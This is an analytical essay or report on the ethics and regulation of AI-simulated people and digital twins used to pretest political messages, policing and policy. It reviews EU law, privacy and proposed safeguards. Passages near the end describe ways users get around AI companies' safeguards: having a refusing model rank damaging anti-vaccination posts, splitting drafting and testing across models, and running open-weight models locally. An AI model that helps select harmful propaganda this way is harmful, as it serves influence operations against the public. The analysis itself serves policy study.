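| Ordinary poll | Answering the questions | The answers the person chose to give | Nobody, if the pollster was honest about the purpose |
| Persona inferred from group data | Often nothing | How people with similar traits tend to answer | No particular person, though possibly the group |
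| Digital twin of a named person | At most, supplying the original data | Likely answers to any question | The person it copies |

A woman who answers a pollster's call can decline to say what she thinks about abortion. If the pollster has an accurate simulation of her, refusing no longer keeps her view private. This resembles reading someone's diary and putting it back. The diary's owner may never find out or suffer any loss, but most people would say the reader has wronged her.

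Defenders can reply to the first premise that people predict each other's opinions all the time. A husband doesn't need permission to guess how his wife will vote. But he uses what she has chosen to show him, whereas a company might simulate her using records she gave to someone else for another purpose. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, lists factors that count against an influence, including breach of an assumed contract about the use of personal information, involvement in mass surveillance, and giving one group power over another.

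Some twins were made with their subjects' agreement, so the second premise doesn't hold for them. The Americans who gave Park's team two-hour interviews, for example, were paid volunteers. But agreeing to take part in research isn't the same as agreeing to let a political party test attack advertisements on your twin. People who take a survey hear each question and can refuse to answer it, whereas a twin can answer questions that nobody had thought of when its subject signed the consent form.

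Personas inferred from group data raise a different problem, because they can be used to predict the behavior of people who never agreed to take part. Suppose 1,000 nurses agree to interviews, and a company uses the interviews to predict accurately how nurses in general will respond to a pay offer. The prediction also covers a nurse who refused to be interviewed. Susser and colleagues point out that data about groups can expose weaknesses that people don't see in themselves. In the Cambridge Analytica case, a few hundred thousand people took a quiz, and the company obtained data on perhaps as many as 87 million Facebook users through their friends. A good enough group persona could predict how those users would respond without data from their accounts.

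It is hard to say that the company has wronged the nurse who refused, because the company knows nothing she told anyone in confidence. If everybody covered by a generalisation had to consent to it, doctors couldn't estimate the risks of smoking and pollsters couldn't report what pensioners think. So the first premise is too strong if it gives each person control over facts about people like them.

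The group might still object that it was treated unfairly. Luo and colleagues call a simulation "extractivist" when it derives value from a community's experience without giving anything back, getting consent or letting the community help decide how to use it. The objection is strongest when people had no real choice about supplying the data. Benefit claimants, for example, have to fill in forms to get money for food. An agency that used those forms to simulate how claimants would react to cuts would be taking advantage of that need. The objection is much weaker for a persona built from published census totals.

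*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy conflicts with privacy when political parties simulate voters. More data about real people makes a simulation more useful, but the data may include their political opinions, which are especially sensitive. But a party with a good simulation may not need to collect as many new opinions. Novelli told Karpas that personas which reproduce only the statistical make-up of a population are probably acceptable, depending on the purpose and the risk. Data-protection law also treats data about identifiable people differently from statistics.

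However, contact with the people simulated is a poor test of whether a simulation is acceptable. A police force may never speak to the drivers it simulates, but they will encounter the checkpoint it decides to build. If the checkpoint is unjust, it wrongs them whether or not anyone took their data improperly, and the simulation has contributed to that wrong.

### Representation

The third objection is about authority:

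1. Officials who say they have the public's agreement need to have got it from the public.
2. A correct prediction that people would agree is not agreement.
3. Officials who have the prediction will be tempted to treat it as agreement.

*Conclusion:* an accurate simulation can take the place of the people it represents.

Suppose a council correctly predicts that 70 per cent of residents would accept a waste incinerator. The prediction is useful, but no resident has agreed to the incinerator or had a chance to ask for a smaller one or a different site. Residents might also have changed their minds after hearing from the neighbours who would live beside it.

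To keep a simulation from replacing deliberation in this way, Luo and colleagues want it to meet three preconditions before it informs an important decision:

1. *Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.* Developers should check the model against what members of the group report, as well as against historical data. They should collect data for adjusting the model together with the group, and state which differences within it the model can't capture. If they can't do this, officials should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently in the policy record.
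2. *Nobody should simulate a population without its participation.* Those affected should help to design the simulation, validate it and interpret the results.
3. *Nobody should simulate without accountability.* The official record should name who commissioned the work, chose the scenarios and checked the model. The body that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected should have a formal way to contest it.

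The first precondition matters even if the simulation is accurate. Suppose tenants in one district rarely report damp because the council has ignored their complaints for years. A simulation could correctly predict that they won't complain if the council cuts housing inspections. An official who read this as a neutral finding would cut inspections where tenants had already been treated worst.

Luo and colleagues want participation to be constitutive, meaning that people help to set the terms of the exercise. They contrast this with consultative participation, in which people only comment on finished results. If a benefits office simulates a new payment schedule, it might consult claimants by showing them a chart of predicted spending and inviting comments. Constitutive participation would let claimants decide beforehand that the simulation should also count missed meals and include a month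 when the payment arrives late. Claimants would also get the results in plain language, with an account of what the model leaves out, before those results shape any recommendation.

This could make a simulation more accurate as well as fairer, because claimants know things about their lives that a technical reviewer doesn't. But Luo and colleagues also count any divergence between the model and the community's own account as a failure of the model. What people say they believe can be a poor guide to what they do, as in the tree-planting task, so a simulation could contradict their account and still be right. The rule makes more sense for deciding who has the final say than for testing accuracy.

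The participation requirement also works as a veto. An immigrant community is very unlikely to help design a simulation of deportation raids, so an agency that followed the rule couldn't run one. Luo and colleagues would probably welcome that result, since such a simulation is one of their main examples of misuse. A veto is less attractive when a tax office wants to simulate evasion, because evaders who helped with the design would learn how to avoid detection. The office could involve ordinary taxpayers instead, but a police force could use the same argument to leave out the people it intends to police. The preconditions don't settle who may speak for a community in such cases.

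### Conditions for political parties

Novelli and colleagues write about parties instead of governments and set more permissive conditions. They turn the limits that Novelli described to Karpas into minimum requirements. When a party is comparing messages or strategies, the requirements get stricter as the risk increases. But a party that wants to learn how voters form views together needs real people, even when little is at stake.

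| Use | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas, even ones based only on a prompt |
| Real but fairly reversible choices, such as where to send staff | Simulated voters based on real data, with a quick check by real people |
| Paid advertising and targeting | A check by real people, then evidence from live groups or experiments before launch |
| Learning how voters form views together | A focus group of real people, with AI only assisting |

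They sum up the rule as "simulation narrows options, but only human deliberation authorizes them". Officers follow this rule when they use GovTech Singapore's Echo only to collect possible objections.

Most of these requirements guard against error, so an accurate simulation would weaken the case for them. If live groups always confirmed the simulated result, a campaign manager would soon ask why the party was still paying for them. Novelli and colleagues give two reasons that would still apply. First, a party that stops talking to voters loses the skill of interpreting what they say, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and can't quickly recover it in a crisis. Second, parties may go from using simulation to test policies to using it to choose them by predicted popularity. A defender could call that democratic because voters would get what they want, but parties are also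 supposed to argue for policies that are not yet popular, and a party that dropped every such policy after a simulation would never try to change anyone's mind.

They also rule out three uses however well the simulation works:

- Simulating another party's voters to design attacks.
- Using personas to refine messages meant to keep certain groups from voting.
- Producing disinformation with a framing refined on simulated focus groups.

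Suppressing votes and spreading disinformation are wrong even without a simulation, and a simulation makes them more effective. The ban on simulating another party's voters is harder to justify. Parties may legitimately criticise their opponents' records, and they already poll their opponents' supporters to find out which criticisms those voters care about. Testing a truthful attack on personas first doesn't make it dishonest. The ban would be easier to defend if it covered only the testing of attacks that deceive voters or exploit their weaknesses.

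### What officials would do otherwise

Defenders of simulation reply that the alternative is usually the guesswork officials already rely on, rarely a well-attended public debate, and that an accurate simulation would be better informed and no less democratic. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to officials predicting public reactions at all. It doesn't answer the worry about authority, because a percentage based on 100,000 simulated citizens looks much more like a public verdict than a minister's hunch does.

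They can also say that consultations miss many people. Novelli and colleagues note that a focus group usually has six to ten members and lasts up to two hours, and that recruitment favours people with flexible schedules, such as students and pensioners. One or two confident speakers can dominate the discussion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley points out that human focus groups left out the poor. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* adds that simulated constituents can provide data on populations too small to measure reliably. For example, a national poll of 1,000 people might include two deaf parents of young children, or none.

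If the simulation is as accurate as this argument assumes, officials can use it to learn what such people would probably say, which is better than not hearing from them at all. But it gives the people themselves no more power than before. Unless she learns what happened, a deaf parent whose persona objected to a school closure can't check whether the council understood the objection, offer to drop it in return for a bus, or vote against the councillors for ignoring it.

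Officials can get much of the benefit without this drawback by using the simulation to find out whom to invite. Suppose a council plans to stop running a bus service after 10 p.m., and 30 of the 40 people at its public meeting are retired. In the simulation, cleaners who finish work at midnight strongly oppose the change. The council could then send someone to the bus station at midnight to ask cleaners what they think, and involve them in the decision before the timetable is final, rather than record their predicted views and count them as consulted.

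## Which safeguards could work

A law or professional code could require a council that has simulated its cleaners to also talk to the real ones at the bus station. Other rules could forbid the worst uses of simulation. All such rules would be hard to enforce because pretests happen in private, and nobody can tell from a poster, a police line or a new tax whether its designers first tried it on simulated people.

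Simulation also leaves fewer traces than older methods. A campaign that tests 50 versions of an advertisement online has to show all 50 to real people, and public archives of political advertising may keep copies. If it tests them on simulated personas, outsiders see only the version it chooses. Most safeguards therefore apply to the personal data that go into a simulation, access to the language model, or the message or measure that follows.

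How much they achieve depends on the user, so it helps to try each one on the same four:

- A political party tests advertisements for an election.
- A commercial vendor sells simulated people to clients, as Aaru and Simile do.
- A military influence unit tests covert messages for a foreign audience.
- An interior ministry tests ways of policing protests, using an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines.

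The table shows roughly how far each safeguard reaches, assuming that all four are in the European Union.

| Safeguard | Party | Vendor | Military unit | Interior ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Extreme cases | Extreme cases | Exempt | Extreme cases |
| EU ban on predicting crime from profiles | Doesn't apply | Only in work for the police | Exempt | Named people only |
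| EU data-protection law | Digital twins | Digital twins | Mostly exempt | Separate police rules |
| EU political advertising rules | The finished advertisement | Perhaps its records | Hard to enforce | Seldom apply |
| AI companies' rules | If the company notices | If the company notices | Only on a hosted model | No |
| Screening of clients | If it hires a vendor | Up to the vendor | If it hires a vendor | No |
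| Disclosure codes | Published results | Published results and reports to clients | No | No |
| Check on real people | If a rule requires it | If clients demand it | Would risk secrecy | Seldom possible for a crackdown |

### The EU's bans on manipulation and on predicting crime

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. An amending law came into force in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as data checks and human oversight, to 2027 and 2028. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the law did not roll back anything already in force.

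Under the amended text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban on manipulation applies only if four things are true:

1. The AI system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
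3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with significant harm as a condition.

The frightening flu letter to people who live alone would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because getting vaccinated does them no significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give a similar example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A firm that used the same letter to sell lonely people a worthless treatment for their life savings could meet the harm condition. But the ban concerns an AI system that uses the technique, and in a pretest the system uses it only on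 personas. The firm then uses it on real people through a printed letter. A court might treat the simulation and the letter as one practice, though the ban's wording doesn't clearly require it to.

Harm is harder to establish when a party runs a misleading advertisement, because the damage from misinformed votes is spread over a whole electorate. The Act's high-risk list includes AI meant to influence how people vote, but it leaves out tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A party could argue that this exception covers its simulated personas, since voters see the finished advertisement but not the personas' answers.

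The ban on crime prediction covers only AI that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission says that the ban doesn't cover scoring districts for burglary risk to decide where to send patrols. An interior ministry could therefore simulate how many people in each district would join a riot. But if the ministry built a digital twin of a known activist to predict whether he would throw stones, it would come close to the banned practice, unless it already had verifiable facts linking him to a crime.

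Many cases will fall between these two. Suppose the simulation shows that unemployed men under 25 are the most likely to riot, and the ministry's software then gives a named 23-year-old a high risk score because he fits the description. The Commission counts that as profiling, so the ban may apply. The law applies when officials go from studying a population to assessing a particular person, which most pretests of policing don't require.

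The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs it, so neither the military unit nor its contractors have to comply. It does cover police work, including the prevention of threats to public security. A police planning office that simulates a march is therefore subject to the Act, but an intelligence service running the same simulation for national security is exempt. A government could avoid the rules by having an intelligence service run the simulation on national security grounds. The exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices, so using an open-weight model is no excuse. To enforce the Act, an inspector would first have to know that the simulation existed.

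Enforcement has been slow even where the law is clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect, and responsibility was split among many national bodies. There is no evidence so far that the bans have stopped a pretest.

The EU AI Act's bans restrict legitimate research very little. The Act excludes systems developed solely for science, and the Commission expressly permits experiments on how people respond to deceptive AI. But the Act also leaves developers free to try manipulative techniques before a product goes on sale, so a vendor could spend a year tuning a persuasive chatbot on simulated personas before the ban on manipulation applied.

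### Whether a digital twin is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That clearly includes the interview or survey answers used to build a digital twin of a named woman. It is less clear whether it includes the answers the twin generates, since she never gave them and they may be wrong.

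The GDPR probably covers digital twins too. It defines profiling as automated use of personal data to "analyse or predict" things such as someone's preferences, interests or behaviour, which is close to a description of a digital twin. The EU's rules on political advertising treat data that place someone in a political or religious category as sensitive "regardless of whether that categorisation is true". It would be odd if inaccurate predictions of people's opinions exempted a company from the GDPR.

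Removing the woman's name may not keep her anonymous. If every yes-or-no question split the population evenly and independently, 26 answers would single out one person among 60 million, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. Real answers are correlated, so it would take more than 26, but each twin in Twin-2K-500 is built from answers to 500 questions. To attach a name to those answers, someone would also need a second source that contains some of the same facts. In a summary of changes to its ethics code, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) warned that AI makes re-identification easier.

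If a twin is personal data, the GDPR normally requires whoever makes it to have a legal ground, tell the person it simulates, and let them see the data. Using data about political opinions requires a stricter ground, often explicit consent. People can't use these rights if nobody tells them about the twin, but a data-protection authority can inspect a vendor's files. The GDPR therefore constrains vendors that depend on thousands of interviews, and political parties that build twins from their voter files. Police forces follow a separate directive with weaker rights for individuals, and national security lies outside EU law.

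A persona drawn from census totals describes no particular person, so the GDPR doesn't cover it. That exemption gives users a reason to prefer cruder simulations. Their lower accuracy would hamper a manipulator, but also a health service trying to understand a group the model mostly describes in stereotypes.

### Rules on political advertising

The EU's political advertising rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. They deal mainly with the finished advertisement. The publisher must label it, name the sponsor and attach a notice that includes the amount spent. A party may target people online only with personal data it collected from them with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by religion, political opinion or other sensitive traits.

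Suppose a party's simulation shows that devout Catholics respond best to one message and that a second message works fairly well on everybody. The party can't use profiles to target Catholics online with the first message, though it can still advertise in a parish newsletter, and it can show the second message to everyone. The rules therefore make it much less useful to learn which groups respond to a message, but they barely reduce the value of finding the message that works best overall.

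The European Union's rules on political advertising might also cover pretests, and no other rules come as close to creating a public record of them. The EU defines political advertising to include the "preparation" of a message, so a firm that a party pays to test drafts could count as a provider of political advertising services. It would then have to keep records for seven years of what it did, who paid and how much. Authorities could normally get those records within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the month before an election. Journalists and approved researchers could also ask for them.

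It is unsettled whether the rules cover vendors who sell this testing, because the definition of a provider excludes "purely ancillary services" and a vendor could argue that testing is ancillary. The duty to keep records also seems to fall only on those who sell a service, so it would not apply to a party whose own staff question 1,000 personas on a general chatbot. Applying the rules to vendors might therefore mainly encourage parties to do the testing themselves.

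The rules also bar foreign sponsors from buying political advertising services in the three months before an election. A foreign military unit that posts through fake accounts already hides its identity, so it has little reason to obey the ban.

### American limits on military propaganda

American law protects Americans, but largely not foreigners, from the US military's propaganda. Section 2241a of title 10 of the US Code bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it. The National Security Act forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The better-known Smith–Mundt Act governs the State Department and US international broadcasters, not the Pentagon.

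All these limits depend on whom a message is meant to reach. Special Operations Command would break none of these limits if it tested a message on simulated Indonesians and then sent it to real ones. The limits also don't clearly prevent tests on simulated Americans, as long as no propaganda follows. A unit might have an innocent reason for such tests, since it could check its software against good American polls. But it would then have a working simulation of the American public, and only the ban on using it would protect Americans.

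### AI companies' rules and what their reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models for influence operations, and both publish reports about customers they have caught. Anthropic's exposure of the Iranian propagandists, for example, is evidence that enforcement sometimes works. But the reports cover only the operations the companies found, so readers can't tell from them what share goes undetected. The known cases mostly involve writing and planning, not tests on simulated audiences.

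Pretests should be harder to catch than posted propaganda. An investigator can compare a suspicious post with other accounts on the network, but a request to answer as a 45-year-old nurse and rate a slogan could come from a student, an advertiser, a political party or an army. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 customers run synthetic surveys on a company's model and 10 of them are preparing influence operations. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 9 guilty customers and about 500 innocent ones. Suspending everyone flagged would do far more damage to market research and social science than to propaganda.

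Teaching models to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem. As the tests on anti-vaccination posts showed, a model that won't write such a post may still help a user pick the most damaging one from a set. The user can also write the drafts with one model and test them with another.

The ministry avoids company rules entirely by downloading a model, and a military unit can do the same. Withholding future open-weight models would come too late to make much difference, because detailed data about people have improved simulations more than newer models have. If that pattern holds, restricting detailed personal data will limit simulations more than restricting language models will.

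### Screening clients and guarding interviews

When Park and colleagues first published their interview study in 2024, they proposed two levels of access to the simulated participants. Researchers could get combined results on a fixed set of tasks, but only those with approved projects could get individual answers to new questions. Whoever approves the projects could refuse a request to find out what most frightens a religious minority, and could log what approved users asked.

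Restricting access would keep the party and the military unit away from those 1,052 people's twins. It would not stop a vendor that pays for its own interviews, or a ministry that already holds tax, benefit and police records on everyone in the country. It also makes independent checks harder, and the people who control access here include founders of a company that sells simulations. An outside body, such as a university data archive, would be a better gatekeeper. Nobody has shown that the arrangement has prevented any misuse.

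Vendors are well placed to screen clients because they know who is paying and can see the messages being tested, while an AI company may see only the questions put to personas. The European Commission expects providers of AI systems to exclude banned uses in their contracts and to act when they learn of misuse, particularly on platforms they run themselves. It doesn't want them to monitor customers generally. A vendor could reasonably ask each political or government client what it plans to do with the results, and refuse to test messages meant to keep people from voting.

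But a vendor that turns down a client loses the fee, and a rival may take the work. Outsiders can't see how often vendors turn clients away, so a promise to screen them gives little assurance without an audit. Overly strict screening would also hurt small charities and foreign researchers, who are less familiar to sales teams than large companies are.

### What survey researchers now have to disclose

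Professional bodies have moved faster than regulators on labelling. AAPOR members amended their ethics code in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated respondents are not participants, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must state how they generated the responses, what the AI did, how people checked its work and how many humans answered.

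The last requirement would have changed how readers saw the Public Sentiment Institute's sample of 373 people and 114 AI agents. If the people had been a random sample, the margin of error for 373 answers would be about 5.1 points. Counting the agents as people would raise the total to 487 answers and lower the margin to 4.4, making the poll look more precise even though no more people had been surveyed. The code would also have kept Aaru's respondents from being called "people" in a story about trust in doctors. Among that month's cases, 50+1 (2026), which collects and averages polls, found one release that disclosed its use of AI agents only at the bottom. 50+1 refuses to include synthetic polls.

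The Insights Association, an American trade body, tells researchers in its *Code in Action* guidance not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation. The International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar publish a code, ICC/Esomar (2025), that more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognize. It allows researchers to reuse personal data only in line with the purpose for which it was collected. A vendor that turned old customer surveys into digital twins of the respondents to test attack ads would have trouble meeting that condition.

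The ICC/Esomar code also distinguishes research from direct action to change the attitudes of people whose data the researcher used, and requires separate consent for such action. A pretest can fall outside this requirement. If a party tests a message on AI twins of 1,000 people and then sends it to a million others, it doesn't need consent from those million under this rule, because the test didn't use their data.

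These codes cover published results much better than private ones. When a client commissions research for its own use, AAPOR's members owe their disclosures to the client and must keep the client's findings confidential. A vendor that followed the code perfectly would tell a political party how it had made the personas, but would tell the public nothing. This is sensible for ordinary business research, where a company may not want rivals to learn about its next product, but it means better disclosure codes would still leave pretests secret.

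For simulations that inform policy, Luo and colleagues propose that developers also publish a report on who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results, and where it has succeeded or failed. Developers would update the report for each new use. This record could help people who challenge a decision in court. American discrimination law generally requires them to trace the decision to somebody, which is difficult when the simulation's design choices are undisclosed.

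Luo and colleagues think even voluntary rules could work, because few people build these simulations for policy and elected officials fear blame for relying on a faulty one. This is plausible for a city council or a health ministry, but much less so for a military unit whose work is secret. Reports of this kind are still only a proposal, and a detailed report could also show a hostile government how to build a better simulation. Publishing the methods and errors while withholding the personal data and the most harmful findings would reduce that risk.

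### Requiring a check on real people

A required trial on real people is the best-supported safeguard, at least against error. In Doudkin and colleagues' study, a human trial exposed the simulation's mistake. A small trial can also correct effects that a simulation exaggerates.

Detecting a 4-point difference between two messages takes about 5,000 people, which costs $12,500 at $2.50 each. A national party can easily afford that, but it would take a quarter of a local candidate's $50,000 advertising budget. A rule could reasonably exempt small campaigns, brainstorming and early drafts, and apply once somebody plans to spend a lot of money or make a decision that is hard to reverse.

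A dishonest message can still pass a trial on real people, and the trial helps the manipulator who runs it. They will be more confident that the winning message works, and will waste less money on messages that only fool personas. Independent validation has the same drawback. Both measures should therefore be used everywhere if the main fear is inaccurate simulations, but it is better that propagandists never adopt them if the fear is accurate ones.

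Testing a message on people helps against secrecy, because any participant can leak it. The ministry can't run such a trial of a crackdown, but it could show an independent reviewer its simulation's forecasts of past protests, provided the model wasn't trained on their outcomes.

### Finding out what a ministry has simulated

Outsiders learn about government simulations mostly from documents. Biddle learned of Special Operations Command's plans from a list of technology the command hoped to buy. POSIM's builders published a paper about their experiments on calming online anger. Neither disclosure required anyone to detect a simulation from its effects.

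Governments could build on this by requiring every public body to log the simulations it uses in decisions about policing, benefits or public messages. The log would record who commissioned each simulation, which options they tested and what they did with the result. Logs of secret work could go to a judge or a parliamentary committee instead of the public. Inspectors could search the public body's computers for simulations missing from the log, and staff who objected to a test would have somewhere to report it. This proposal extends Luo and colleagues' demand for a traceable chain of decisions, and neither has been tested.

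A log would add some paperwork to harmless projects such as Singapore's Echo, though less than a formal public consultation. The log's weakness is that it needs an inspector whom the minister can't dismiss. Where courts and parliament answer to the government, an interior ministry with an open-weight model and its own records can ignore every safeguard in the table. The ministry would then face only practical limits, mainly that frightened people hide their opinions from the surveys, files and social networks it would use to build the simulation.
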